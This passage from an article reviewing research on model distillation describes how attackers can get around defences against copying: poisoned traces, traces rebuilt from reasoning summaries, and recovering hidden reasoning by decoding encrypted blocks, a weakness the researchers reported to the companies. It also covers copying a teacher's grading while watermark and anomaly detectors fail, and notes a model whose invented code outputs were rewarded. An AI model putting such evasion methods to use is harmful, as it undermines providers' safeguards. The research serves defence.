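Simple filtering was much less effective here. The researchers discarded every trace that contained a long repetition or characters from an unexpected script, but this raised passive students' scores by only 2.6 points for antidistillation sampling and 5.5 for Product-of-Experts. Libon and colleagues had more success with a similar idea, perhaps because they removed only the repetition and kept the rest of the trace. Neither team combined cleaning with reweighting. Allouah and colleagues call their results a lower bound because their attacker never sends another request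 or repairs a trace.

### Continuing with reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier tests of distillation defences, including Anthropic's own and those by academics, measured the student model immediately after fine-tuning, although developers rarely stop training at that point. They added reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer.

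An attacker can fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers and then train it further with reinforcement learning. In one study, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, averaged 19.8 per cent on three mathematics tests after fine-tuning alone, 24.3 per cent after reinforcement learning alone, and 30.5 per cent after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat fine-tuning for every model in the main comparison except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model tended to write program code and then invent the code's output, and the rewards reinforced this habit.

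Fine-tuning on a teacher's text increases the number of problems that a student can solve at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning makes occasional successes more reliable, but it has nothing to reward if the student never succeeds. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and gets eight tries at it, the chance of at least one correct answer is less than 1 per cent. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance is about 34 per cent. Copied data can therefore be valuable even if the student still gets most answers wrong after fine-tuning.

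#### Poisoned traces

Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with two small students, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, and larger Qwen models as teachers. They set the defence's strength by how much accuracy the teacher lost relative to its normal score. The table gives average scores, before and after reinforcement learning (RL), on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, which is about as hard as MATH500.

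| Traces used for fine-tuning | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Normal | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Poisoned, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Poisoned, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Poisoned, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning erased the effect of low and mild poisoning. But the student reached 40.3 per cent with no copied data, and even normal traces added only 0.3 points, so the defence had little gain to remove. The gain was larger on Minerva Math alone, where normal traces added 2.5 points and mildly poisoned ones added 2.3.

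The Llama student is a better test, because normal traces added 3.6 points to what it reached with reinforcement learning alone. Here the defence worked, and students trained on poisoned traces ended up two to three points below the student that had copied nothing. At the milder setting, they trailed students trained on normal traces by 1.4 points before reinforcement learning and by 5.6 points after it. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned teacher may just have been a worse teacher, and they doubt that any provider would accept a 10 per cent loss of accuracy. Both points are reasonable, but the attacker would still have done better without the data. The attacker did not clean or reweight the traces, which might have changed the result.

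#### Traces rebuilt from summaries

The evidence against reasoning summaries as a defence is stronger. Trace inversion, the earlier method for expanding a summary into a full trace, needs a specially trained model. Javaheri and colleagues instead used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary open model no larger than the student, to write out a full solution from the summary and the answer.

The first test used an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that the rebuilt traces could be compared with the real ones. All scores below were measured after reinforcement learning. In the second round, the student repeated both kinds of training on harder problems.

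| Traces used for fine-tuning | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Real, one round | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt, one round | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Real, two rounds | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt, two rounds | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on rebuilt traces was two to three points behind on the two harder tests, and one round closed that gap. On GSM8K, though, rebuilt traces left the student 12 points behind and below the student trained without copied data. The researchers mainly compare results on the harder tests, arguing that attackers want a teacher's help with difficult problems. The second round made up the loss on GSM8K but opened a small gap on the harder tests. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a two-point difference is ten problems and could be due to chance.

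Two further experiments suggest that the useful information came from the summaries. When the rebuilding model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, the student gained nothing on the harder tests. Training directly on the summaries improved the student at first, but after reinforcement learning it was no better than one that had copied nothing.

The team then rebuilt reasoning traces from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For comparison, they recovered the full traces of the Claude and GPT models by decoding encrypted reasoning blocks, which still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud. They reported this weakness to the companies. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on the rebuilt traces did about as well as those trained on the real ones. Google had already fixed the weakness, so the Gemini test has no such comparison.

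These tests were easy for the summaries. Half of Claude's traces had 175 tokens or fewer, and a summary of such a short text can include nearly every step, whereas a programming agent's reasoning may run to many thousands of tokens. The commercial teachers were also no better for this student than Qwen, which is open and free. With full traces, the student averaged 29.1 per cent after learning from Claude, 28.8 after GPT-5 mini and 30.5 after Qwen. The result therefore shows that a summary can replace a full trace, but only in a case where an attacker could have used the free model instead.

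The result also depends on a single student model. Qwen2.5 students finished with the same scores whether they had trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or nothing. Two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, performed too poorly before reinforcement learning to be useful in the test.

### Whether useful outputs must leak

Javaheri and colleagues conclude that defences that alter individual responses can prevent copying only by removing information that customers need. A useful response contains much of the reasoning behind it, and another model can use that information to write an approximate trace of that reasoning. The trace only has to help the student model solve a harder problem now and then, because reinforcement learning will make the success more reliable. Leaving steps out of a proof, for example, hurts a mathematician who asked for it as much as a copier who sends the same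 request.

They think hiding a harmful pattern in otherwise complete text does not avoid the problem. They compare such patterns to watermarks, the statistical signals that some systems place in a model's choice of words. Rewriting the text can often remove a watermark.

The argument is convincing for tasks where a program can check the answers. For a legal memo or a business plan, there is no automatic reward to correct what the student learned badly, so damage from a defence might last longer. Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power than any other stage of training after pretraining, so a defence that forces the attacker to do more of it has some value even if the student eventually catches up. Nobody has measured how much extra computing power the attackers in these experiments needed to make up for a defence.

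The students trained with reinforcement learning in these tests all had at most three billion parameters, and all the tasks were mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar results for programming agents, which produce many intermediate outputs that a copier could use, but they have not tested this. They also compared two existing models with 32 billion parameters. The one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 93.6 per cent, and the one distilled from R1 averaged 91.4. This supports the claim that attackers would want to use reinforcement learning, but the comparison did not test whether reinforcement learning defeats a defence at that size.

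The researchers think it is more promising to examine many related requests together, though providers struggle to link an extractor's accounts quickly enough. They also accept blocking a dangerous subject altogether.

### Copying the teacher's judgement

When no program can check an answer, a strong model can grade it, and the grade can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's requests to Claude in the February campaign included this kind of grading. The student model trains on its own attempts rather than the teacher's text, so hiding or rewording the teacher's reasoning does not defend against this.

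Using the teacher as a grader takes many requests. One pass through 8,000 questions, with eight attempts at each, needs 64,000 grades. Volume limits and bans therefore still work against this method, unless the attacker first copies the grader and then uses the copy, which requires no further requests to the teacher.

Sun and colleagues built such copies from scores alone. In their best result for scoring, 73 per cent of the student's scores were within one point of the teacher's on a ten-point scale, and 54 per cent matched exactly. The next table gives results for a student with 1.7 billion parameters on one of the two sets of prompts. The last two columns show how often it chose the same winner as the teacher between two answers, and how often it put several answers in the same order.

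| Teacher | Exact score | Within one point | Same winner | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36% | 61% | 78% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 67% | 81% | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 35% | 64% | 86% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54% | 73% | 87% | 72% |

The two commercial graders were harder to copy than DeepSeek's open one. Choosing the questions carefully, rather than at random, raised the student's agreement with GPT-5.4 on winners from 74 to 78 per cent.

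Explanations make a grader easier to copy. When GPT-5.4 gave reasons along with its scores, the student agreed with it on the winner 89 per cent of the time on the same prompts. A provider could return only the scores, but customers need the reasons to improve rejected answers.

Sun and colleagues also tested their method against three defences. DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer, lowered the students' accuracy by at most 1.5 points. It was designed to leave the final answer unchanged, and the attacker here wants only that answer, which is a score. A watermark was detectable in the teacher's text, with a test score of 6.9 where anything above 4 counts as detection, but the students scored about −0.2 and −0.3. A detector that checks for unnatural patterns in how a customer's requests differ from each other also did not flag the attack, probably because the method is designed to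 select varied questions.

The researchers did not use their copied graders to train another model, so it's unclear how well the graders would work as a source of rewards. The copy of GPT-5.4 disagreed with the original about which answer was better roughly one time in five. Reinforcement learning can make such errors worse, because the student learns to produce more of the answers that the grader wrongly scores highly. An attacker could periodically check the copy against the teacher, which would take far fewer requests than having the teacher grade every attempt.
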